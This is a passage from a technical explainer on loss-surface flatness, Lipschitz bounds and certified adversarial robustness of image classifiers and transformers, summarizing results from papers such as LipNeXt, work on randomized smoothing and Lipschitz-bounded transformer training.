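The same thing happens in full-size networks. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) rescaled an image classifier's weights without affecting its robustness. Scaling the weights up reduced the largest Hessian eigenvalue from 1,990 to 505, and scaling them down raised it to 7,936.

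### Measures that ignore rescaling

One response is to multiply the curvature by the size of the weights. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, define the relative flatness of one layer as

κ = Σ ⟨wₛ, wₜ⟩ · Tr(Hₛₜ)

where the sum runs over all pairs of rows wₛ and wₜ of the layer's weight matrix, and Hₛₜ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those two rows. Despite the name, a high value means a sharp surface. For a layer with one weight, κ is the squared weight times the curvature. In the example it equals a²b² = 1 for either layer, in all three rows of the table.

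Relative flatness describes typical sensitivity better than worst-case sensitivity. Petzka and colleagues prove that moving a layer's m-dimensional input feature vector in a random direction by a small fraction δ of its length raises the loss by about δ²κ/(2m) on average. They assume that training has reached a minimum and that the correct label stays the same nearby. For a single example, the curvature in the worst direction could be up to m times the average, and an attacker would look for that direction.

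A flatness measure that is unaffected by rescaling doesn't necessarily track the response surface. Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation between relative flatness, which is one such measure, and their sensitivity measures.

*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) takes a more general approach, treating all weights related by a symmetry of the network as a single point and measuring the curvature of the loss over those points. In the example, each point is a value of the product c = ab, and the loss ½(c − 1)² has curvature 1 regardless of which a and b give that product.

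Miyagawa proves a version of Ma and Ying's bound for this measure. The new bound still contains the norm of the first layer, but the norm is computed from one standard set of weights chosen for each point, so rescaling can't change it. Miyagawa also proves that if small deviations from a minimum don't grow on average during training with batch size B and step size s, the new measure is at most 2B/s. This fits Ma and Ying's finding that larger steps and smaller batches gave smaller gradients.

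The symmetries determine which weights to merge but not how to define distance between the merged points. Doubling all distances would divide the measure by four, although a constant in the bound would grow to compensate. The theory also requires squared error and an exact fit. Miyagawa tested the bound on 28 two-layer networks with four inputs, 25 training examples and at most 40 neurons. All 28 satisfied it, but they are much smaller and shallower than modern deep networks.

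Some approximations to relative flatness bring the original problem back. A common one multiplies the squared size of the last layer's weights by the trace of that layer's Hessian. Opazo (2026) shows in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* that adding the same vector to every row of the last layer changes this approximation without changing the probabilities. Suppose a two-class model with one feature has last-layer weights of 1 and −1, with a squared size of 2. Adding 10 to both gives 11 and 9, with a squared size of 202. Both scores rise by the same amount, so softmax gives the same probabilities, but the approximation is 101 times as large. Subtracting the average row from every row before computing the approximation removes the problem.

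### Flatness and adversarial training

Stutz and colleagues provide the best evidence that flatness and robustness are correlated. They studied adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples generated as it learns. Such networks often become more robust on their training images while becoming less robust on new ones. With standard adversarial training, error on adversarial test images was 62.8% at the end of training, compared with 54.6% at the best stopping point.

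They measured the flatness of the robust loss, which is the cross-entropy on adversarial images. For the average case, they made random changes up to half the size of each layer's weights. For the worst case, they searched for the most harmful weight change of up to 0.075% of that size. In each case they recorded how much the robust loss rose. These are some of the results for CIFAR-10:

| Training method | Error on adversarial test images | Average-case rise in robust loss | Worst-case rise |
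|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images | 48.9% | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| Harmful weight changes added during training | 54.3% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| Entropy-SGD (designed to find flat minima) | 58.6% | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| SiLU, a smooth activation function | 60.0% | 1.71 | 4.20 |
| Standard adversarial training | 62.8% | 1.21 | 6.48 |

Across all the models, the correlation between the robust loss and flatness was 0.85 for average-case flatness but only 0.54 for worst-case flatness. Some methods did not follow this trend. Entropy-SGD found the flattest minimum in this table but not the most robust network, and SiLU gave a sharper minimum than standard training but slightly better robustness.

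This correlation doesn't show that a flat ordinary loss makes outputs stable. The robust loss includes the worst input change, so its flatness measures whether robustness persists when the weights change. Stutz and colleagues say that flatness of the ordinary loss can't be expected to correlate with robustness, and they found no correlation between robustness and the largest Hessian eigenvalue.

Confidence may also explain part of the correlation. The standard network's robust loss reached about 4 on test images, while guessing uniformly among ten classes would give 2.3, so the network was very confident in some wrong answers. Making it less confident would lower the robust loss and probably reduce how much that loss rises when the weights change, even if every decision stayed the same.

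Evidence on ordinary minima is less favourable to the idea that flatness makes outputs stable. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that networks trained with regularization, which discourages overfitting, typically reached sharper minima than networks trained without it. The regularized networks were still often more accurate on new data and more robust. The paper interprets sharpness as a sign of how complex the learned function is, in which case hard tasks would require some sharpness.

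### Flat ground around wrong answers

Adversarial examples can lie in very flat regions. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) measured sharpness at the image produced by each step of an attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using the approximation based on the last layer. Sharpness rose to a peak at the decision boundary, then fell almost to zero as the attack moved deeper into the wrong class.

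Their formula for the sharpness at a single input explains why:

sharpness = ‖w‖² · ‖φ‖² · Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

Here w is the last layer's weight matrix, φ is the vector of features it receives, and pⱼ is the predicted probability of class j. With two classes, the sum is 0.5 when both have a probability of 50%, and about 0.02 when one has a probability of 99%. The formula doesn't include the correct label, so a wrong answer looks as flat as an equally confident right one if their feature vectors have the same length.

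Walter and colleagues also multiplied the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50 and ran a weak attack that left the original network with 90% accuracy. With larger factors, the measured sharpness was lower and the loss on most images hardly rose. On an image whose class the attack could change, the loss stayed nearly constant and then rose sharply. They conclude that flatness gives local robustness, within a radius too small to prevent changes of class. But in their formula this scaling multiplies every score by the same factor, so it makes the loss steadier around confident, correct answers without moving the decision boundary.

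A more basic problem with their formal guarantee is that it bounds the rise in loss using curvature but not slope, on the grounds that the slope is zero at a minimum. Opazo points out that only the average slope over the training set has to be zero. Suppose the training set contains the input 1 three times, twice with label 1 and once with label 0. The best model gives label 1 a probability of ⅔, where the slopes for the three examples cancel out. Moving the input to 0.99 raises the loss for label 1 by 0.0023, over 210 times what the guarantee allows. Ma and Ying's bound avoids this problem because it assumes that the network fits every example exactly.

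The missing slope also matters in trained networks. Opazo changed the last-layer features of 2,048 CIFAR-10 test images in five classifiers, by 0.1% of the features' length in the direction that raised the loss fastest. The loss rose by more than the curvature term in every case, and the slope term was typically about 11 times as large. Opazo proves a corrected bound for any feature change of length r:

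rise in loss ≤ G·r + D²r²/8

where G is the slope of the loss with respect to the features and D is the largest distance between two rows of the last layer. This bound held in every test, though for changes of 1% it was typically 38 times the actual rise. It also covers only changes to the features. A guarantee about changes to the image would still need a Lipschitz constant for all the earlier layers, which is the part that is hard to bound tightly.

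### Do fragile weights imply fragile inputs?

The first-layer inequality implies that if a tiny input change can alter the output, so can a small change to the first layer's weights, as long as the factor ‖W‖/‖x‖ is moderate. The converse would be more worrying for language models, because for every harmful change to the embedding matrix there would be a corresponding harmful input.

The argument for the converse goes as follows. The embedding matrix E has one column for each token in the vocabulary. We can write a token as a vector x with a 1 in that token's position and zeros everywhere else, so that Ex is its embedding. If someone changes the matrix by ΔE, an input change δ has the same effect on this token when

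Eδ = ΔE·x

This equation has a solution for every ΔE only if the rank of E equals the number of embedding dimensions, that is, if the tokens' embeddings span the whole space. A vocabulary usually has many more tokens than the embedding has dimensions, so this condition may well hold. It fails for an image classifier with 784 pixels and 1,000 neurons in its first layer, because the rank can't exceed 784.

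Even when a solution δ exists, it may be large. The length of the shortest δ can be as large as the length of ΔE·x divided by the smallest singular value of E. If that singular value is 0.01, matching a shift of length 0.1 in the embedding could require an input change of length 10.

The matching input also doesn't have to correspond to any text. Suppose a model has three tokens with the embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and a weight change moves the first embedding to (1, 0.1). The matching input is (1, 0.1, 0), which is the first token plus a tenth of the second. Text can't include a tenth of a token, so a user who writes text can only switch between existing embeddings, which are usually far apart. The argument therefore applies to someone who can feed vectors directly into the model, but it doesn't show that a small edit to a prompt would have the same effect.

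The argument also matches only one token at a time. A change to the embedding matrix can affect every token in every prompt, and each token would need its own δ. In models that use the same matrix to compute the logits, the change also alters that final step, and no change to the input embeddings can reproduce this effect in general. The argument doesn't cover changes to later layers, so we can't use it to convert the harmful weight directions from the basin experiments into harmful prompts.

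## Can smoothness be built in, and what does it cost?

Developers can build networks whose Lipschitz constant provably stays below a chosen limit. The best image classifiers of this kind are fairly accurate on small images. Language models with a similarly useful limit still predict much worse than ordinary ones.

### Penalizing the slope

The most direct way to make the response surface gentler is to add the size of the Jacobian to the training loss:

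loss + λ · (average of ‖J(x)‖² over the training inputs)

For the model wx with input 1, label 1 and squared error, the penalized loss is (w − 1)² + λw², and the best weight is 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.1, the slope falls from 1 to 0.91, so the prediction is 0.09 too low. The penalty on drift directions in the gas-sensor study was a version of this method.

A Jacobian penalty encourages smoothness but can't guarantee it, because it measures the slope only at the training inputs. A function shaped like a staircase could be flat at all of those inputs and steep in between. Adversarial training has a similar limitation. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that adversarial training lowers the loss on the perturbations that an attack finds, which may not be the worst ones.

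### Limiting every layer

A guarantee requires a limit on the weights. If every layer has a spectral norm of at most 1, and the activation functions never stretch a change, the product bound gives L ≤ 1 for the whole network. Suppose a weight matrix has singular values of 4, 2 and 0.5, and we want none above 1. Here is what one application of each common method does:

| Method | Singular values afterwards | Enforces the limit? |
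|---|---|---|
| Weight decay (shrinks everything, here by 10%) | 3.6, 1.8, 0.45 | Only with some optimizers |
| Spectral normalization (divides by the largest) | 1, 0.5, 0.125 | Yes, if the norm is accurate |
| Spectral hammer (resets only the largest) | 1, 2, 0.5 | No |
| Singular-value cap | 1, 1, 0.5 | Yes |
| Orthogonal layer | 1, 1, 1 | Yes, if exactly orthogonal |

Spectral normalization also shrinks directions that were already within the limit. Capping each singular value at the limit would leave those directions unchanged, but computing all the singular values at every training step is slow. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) approximate the cap with two polynomials that are quick to compute. Their "spectral soft cap" changes each singular value x to x − αx³, then applies x + αx³ to the result. With α = 0.1, this shrinks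 a singular value of 1 by 2.7% but one of 0.2 by only 0.005%.

The soft cap enforces a limit only if we know how much a training step can increase the norm. Muon, a recent optimizer, takes steps with a known maximum spectral norm, so we can set α just large enough to cancel the increase. With Muon, even weight decay enforces a limit. A step of size s adds at most s to the norm w, and decay of strength λ removes λsw, so the norm can't grow past 1/λ. AdamW, a more common optimizer, has no such limit on its steps.

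### Why orthogonal layers waste less slope

A limit on each layer can make a network much flatter than the limit requires. The earlier block, with matrices diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10), has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but a product bound of 100. Spectral normalization turns the matrices into diag(1, 0.01) and diag(0.01, 1), which reduces the block's slope to 0.01, although the limit allows 1. Ten such blocks in a row have a slope of 10⁻²⁰.

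An orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects, so it preserves the length of every change, and the product bound is exact for a chain of such matrices. There are three ways to obtain one:

- A penalty can pull the singular values towards 1. With one weight of 0.5, a standard update gives 0.69, 0.87 and 0.98 in three steps. Developers can usually afford only a few such steps after each training update, so this method only encourages orthogonality.
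- The network can compute its weights from unrestricted numbers θ by a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, such as exp(θ − θᵀ). For a 2-by-2 matrix, the result is a rotation by an angle that training can choose freely.
- The optimizer can move only along the set of orthogonal matrices.

ReLU networks can also lose slope when their weight matrices are limited to norm 1. The function |x| equals max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and both weight matrices in this formula have norm √2. Scaling them down to norm 1 halves the slope, giving ½|x|. Brau and colleagues describe an alternative to ReLU called GroupSort, which sorts small groups of numbers. If we turn x into x/√2 and −x/√2, sort the pair, and divide the difference by √2, we get exactly |x| with no weight matrix norm above 1.

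### Averaging over random noise

Randomized smoothing makes any classifier smoother without changing its weights. It adds Gaussian noise of scale σ to an input many times, classifies every noisy copy and takes the majority vote. If the winning class would get a share p > ½ of infinitely many votes, the result can't change within a distance of

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The mathematics is the same as in the guarantee for noisy weights, but the noise is added to the input. Suppose a classifier with one input switches class at x = 0, and σ = 0.5. At x = 0.64, a share p = 0.9 of the noisy copies stay on the same side, so r = σΦ⁻¹(p) = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, which is the distance to the switch. The vote share changes gradually even though the classifier's output jumps. Brau and colleagues point out that Φ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any original classifier.

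We have to estimate p, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that p is above 0.993, which gives a radius of 2.46σ. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius increases only to 3.81σ.

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the image harder to classify. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) therefore chooses the noise level σ separately for each image. The guarantee requires σ to stay the same for nearby images, so the model that chooses σ is smoothed too. The final radius is the smaller of the two models' radii. On CIFAR-10, the share of images certified at a radius of 0.75 was 20% higher, in relative terms, than with earlier methods that adapt the noise. The method took about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing.

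### The best certified image classifiers

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least r. For a Lipschitz-bounded network, these are the correctly labelled images with a margin above √2·Lr. The best results without random sampling come from Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*:

| Test images | Generated images in training? | Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
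|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 36/255 | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 36/255 | 73.2% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet | No | 36/255 | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet | No | 1 | 22.4% | 41.0% |

The best earlier network in the comparison, from 2025, reached 78.3% on CIFAR-10 and 40.7% on ImageNet at 36/255, using generated images for both.

A radius of 36/255, or 0.14, is small. A change of that length, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, shifts each value by about two-thirds of a brightness step on the 0 to 255 scale. A change of length 1 shifts each value of an ImageNet image by about the same amount. The certificate also covers changes concentrated in a few pixels, if their total length is within the radius.

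LipNeXt uses orthogonal layers and an optimizer that keeps them orthogonal. The network replaces convolution, the usual way of combining neighbouring pixels, because convolution can erase differences. For example, averaging each pixel with its neighbour turns fine black-and-white stripes into plain grey. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on one channel preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, possibly with a change of sign. The proof assumes that pixels leaving one edge return at the opposite edge. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one pixel and combines them with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, its ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

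On 400 ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. This agrees in direction with the law of robustness, under which smooth networks need more parameters.

Some higher figures use a different kind of radius. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 76.1% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 3, but that radius is the sum of the sizes of all the coordinate changes. A perturbation of size 3 spread evenly over the image has an ordinary length of only 0.05. The method also calculates the effect of noise from a linear approximation of the network, so the two results aren't comparable.

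Hu and colleagues argue that randomized smoothing is unsuitable where security is critical, because up to about 0.1% of its certificates may be false. Smoothing also needs thousands of runs per image, while a Lipschitz certificate needs one. But a Lipschitz certificate can be false too, because the proof applies to the function f, while the program that computes f rounds its results. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found such failures even with a certifier that used exact arithmetic and came with a formal proof. Someone who controlled the weights could produce false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii.

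The calculation of L can also go wrong. Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe tests of the reference code for one widely cited method. The code certified 98.42% of MNIST images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that distance succeeded on nearly all of them.

### Transformers with a Lipschitz limit

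Newhouse and colleagues started with small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and compared two that were both about 45% accurate. The one trained with Muon and the soft cap had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, and the one trained with AdamW and weight decay had a bound of 7,618.8. The capped network stayed more accurate under increasingly large adversarial attacks on 2,000 test images. It was less confident on unchanged images, but its confidence fell slowly as the attack grew, while the other network's fell sharply.

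The capped network's bound was about 500 times smaller, but this doesn't show that the network is 500 times as robust, because both numbers are upper bounds and the networks had different margins. The change of optimizer may also have contributed.

Transformers need changes to their design before any finite bound is possible. Newhouse and colleagues removed normalization, divided the attention scores by a larger number and replaced the usual additions to the residual stream with a weighted average:

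x_next = (1 − 1/N) · x + (1/N) · block(x)

where N is the number of layers. With ordinary addition, a block with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can double a change, so 24 additions could multiply it by about 17 million. The weighted average keeps the constant at 1.

A small transformer with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text. The results for 145 million parameters and internet text were much less encouraging. Accuracy here is the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly:

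| Largest norm allowed per weight matrix | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (ordinary transformer) | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 (soft cap) | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

The model with a bound of 10 had a cross-entropy of 5.05, compared with 3.28 for the ordinary model. On average, the bounded model was as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 156 tokens, compared with 27 for the ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model took a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text.

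A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is useless in practice, because it guarantees that the output moves by less than 1 only if the input moves by less than 10⁻²⁶⁴, and the smallest positive number in FP32 is about 10⁻⁴⁵. The bound is so large because it multiplies worst cases. When each weight matrix can have a norm of 16, one feed-forward step has a bound of about 227. Attention is steeper when its inputs are larger, so the calculation also uses the largest activations that the weights could produce.

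No activations that large occurred in a sample of 393,000 tokens. The largest was 160, which suggests that the model operates far from the worst case. But this doesn't replace the missing guarantee, because it covers only those tokens and measures how large the activations are, not how fast they change. For example, sin(1000x) never exceeds 1, but its slope reaches 1,000. For the same reason, the ordinary model's value of 148,480 doesn't show that it is more sensitive, especially since normalization rescales its large activations before later layers use them.

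The weight limits did make training more stable. Training diverged when the design had the same changes but no weight limits. The small activations might also allow lower-precision arithmetic.

Even a bound of 10 barely limits the effect of changing a word. Embeddings in these models are typically about 1 in size, so swapping a token for an unrelated one moves its embedding by about 1.4, and the bound allows the output to move by up to 14. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional image classifiers. They describe one approach for other text models that measures distance by the number of edits, so a certificate can cover, for example, any single edit.

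### Can constrained networks represent every smooth function?

A Lipschitz limit would restrict networks more than necessary if the constrained networks couldn't represent every function the limit allows. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) proves that a modified transformer avoids this problem. Each of its steps is a gradient step on a convex function. Such a step can't move two points further apart if the function's curvature is at most 2/s, where s is the step size. The same threshold applies to gradient steps in training.

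The theorem treats one token as the query and the rest as its context. It covers single-output functions on a bounded region, with a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the query and any fixed constant in the context. Some transformer of this type can approximate any such function as closely as we like while obeying the same limits, however long the context is. The theorem doesn't establish how large the transformer must be or whether training would find it. It also doesn't cover multiple outputs. Ten outputs that each have a Lipschitz constant of 1 can have a joint constant of √10, and Brau and colleagues describe the general case as unsolved.

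Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants*, prove a similar result for ordinary ReLU networks, using a tighter product bound that accounts for some neurons never being active together. For example, the function ½ − |x − ½| has slopes of 1 and −1, but the usual product bound is 2 because that bound counts both sides of the peak at once. Applying the function 20 times raises the usual bound to about a million, while theirs stays at 1.

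With this bound held fixed, deeper networks can approximate any function of d inputs as closely as we like, provided the function has more than about d/2 + 1 derivatives. This requirement is mild for two inputs, but an ImageNet-size input would require more than 75,000 derivatives, so we can conclude little about image classifiers from the theorem.

### A small cost in regression

Shi and colleagues also tested their bound as a training penalty. They fitted networks 8 neurons wide to 500 noisy points from known functions of one or two inputs. In one setting, the penalty reduced the steepest measured slope by 56%, from 34.3 to 15.2, while the average squared error rose by 2%. Over 100 repetitions, that rise was smaller than the uncertainty in the averages.

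The true function in this setting had a maximum slope of 12.6, so most of the slope that the penalty removed was unnecessary and probably came from fitting noise.

This was one of 24 settings, and the slope fell in all of them, by 31% to 75%. With two inputs the error also fell every time, but with one input it usually rose, by as much as 28%. The largest rise came in a setting with little noise, where there was less unnecessary slope to remove.

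### Does the cost come from the task, the training or the bound?

For images, the task itself probably accounts for little of the accuracy lost at small radii. Suppose every known cat picture is at least 2r from every known dog picture. A classifier can score a picture by taking half its distance to the nearest known cat minus half its distance to the nearest known dog, and answer "dog" when the score is positive. This score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and it labels all the known pictures correctly with a guaranteed radius of r. At r = 0.14 the required gap is only 0.28, and pictures of different things are usually much further apart. But the score may do badly on new pictures, so the harder problem is to find a smooth function that generalizes.

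LipNeXt's results suggest that training also affects accuracy. Adding generated images to one version's training data raised its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 79.2% and its ordinary accuracy from 85.0% to 88.2%, with the same Lipschitz limit. Recovering all the lost accuracy this way would take much more data, though. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. The target radius also affects accuracy. On ImageNet, training for a radius of 1 instead of 36/255 reduced ordinary accuracy from 57.0% to 41.0%, with the same architecture and limit on L.

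Loose bounds matter less when a network is trained with them from the start. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, used the plain product bound as the limit and replaced each ReLU with the pair (cos x, sin x). The pair's slope always has length 1, so a small change in x keeps its size. At most of the limits they tested, their classifiers had a lower cross-entropy than those from four other, more elaborate methods.

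Rescaling the neurons of an existing network can tighten its bound without changing the function it computes. On a small MNIST classifier, this reduced the product bound from 26.8 to 21.9 in 31 seconds. A method based on semidefinite programming reached 17.9 but took almost five minutes.

For language models, most of the 10²⁶⁴ must come from the looseness of the bound. Adding the word "not" to a prompt may have to change the gap between two logits by 10. If the embeddings involved are about 1 apart, that takes a slope of roughly 10. Finer distinctions may need more, but it is hard to see how any could need 10²⁶⁴. In Farid's measurements, the trained Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, stretched the worst small perturbation about 1,000-fold, which also suggests a much smaller number. That figure is an average over eight short prompts, however, and a guarantee would have to cover every possible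 input.
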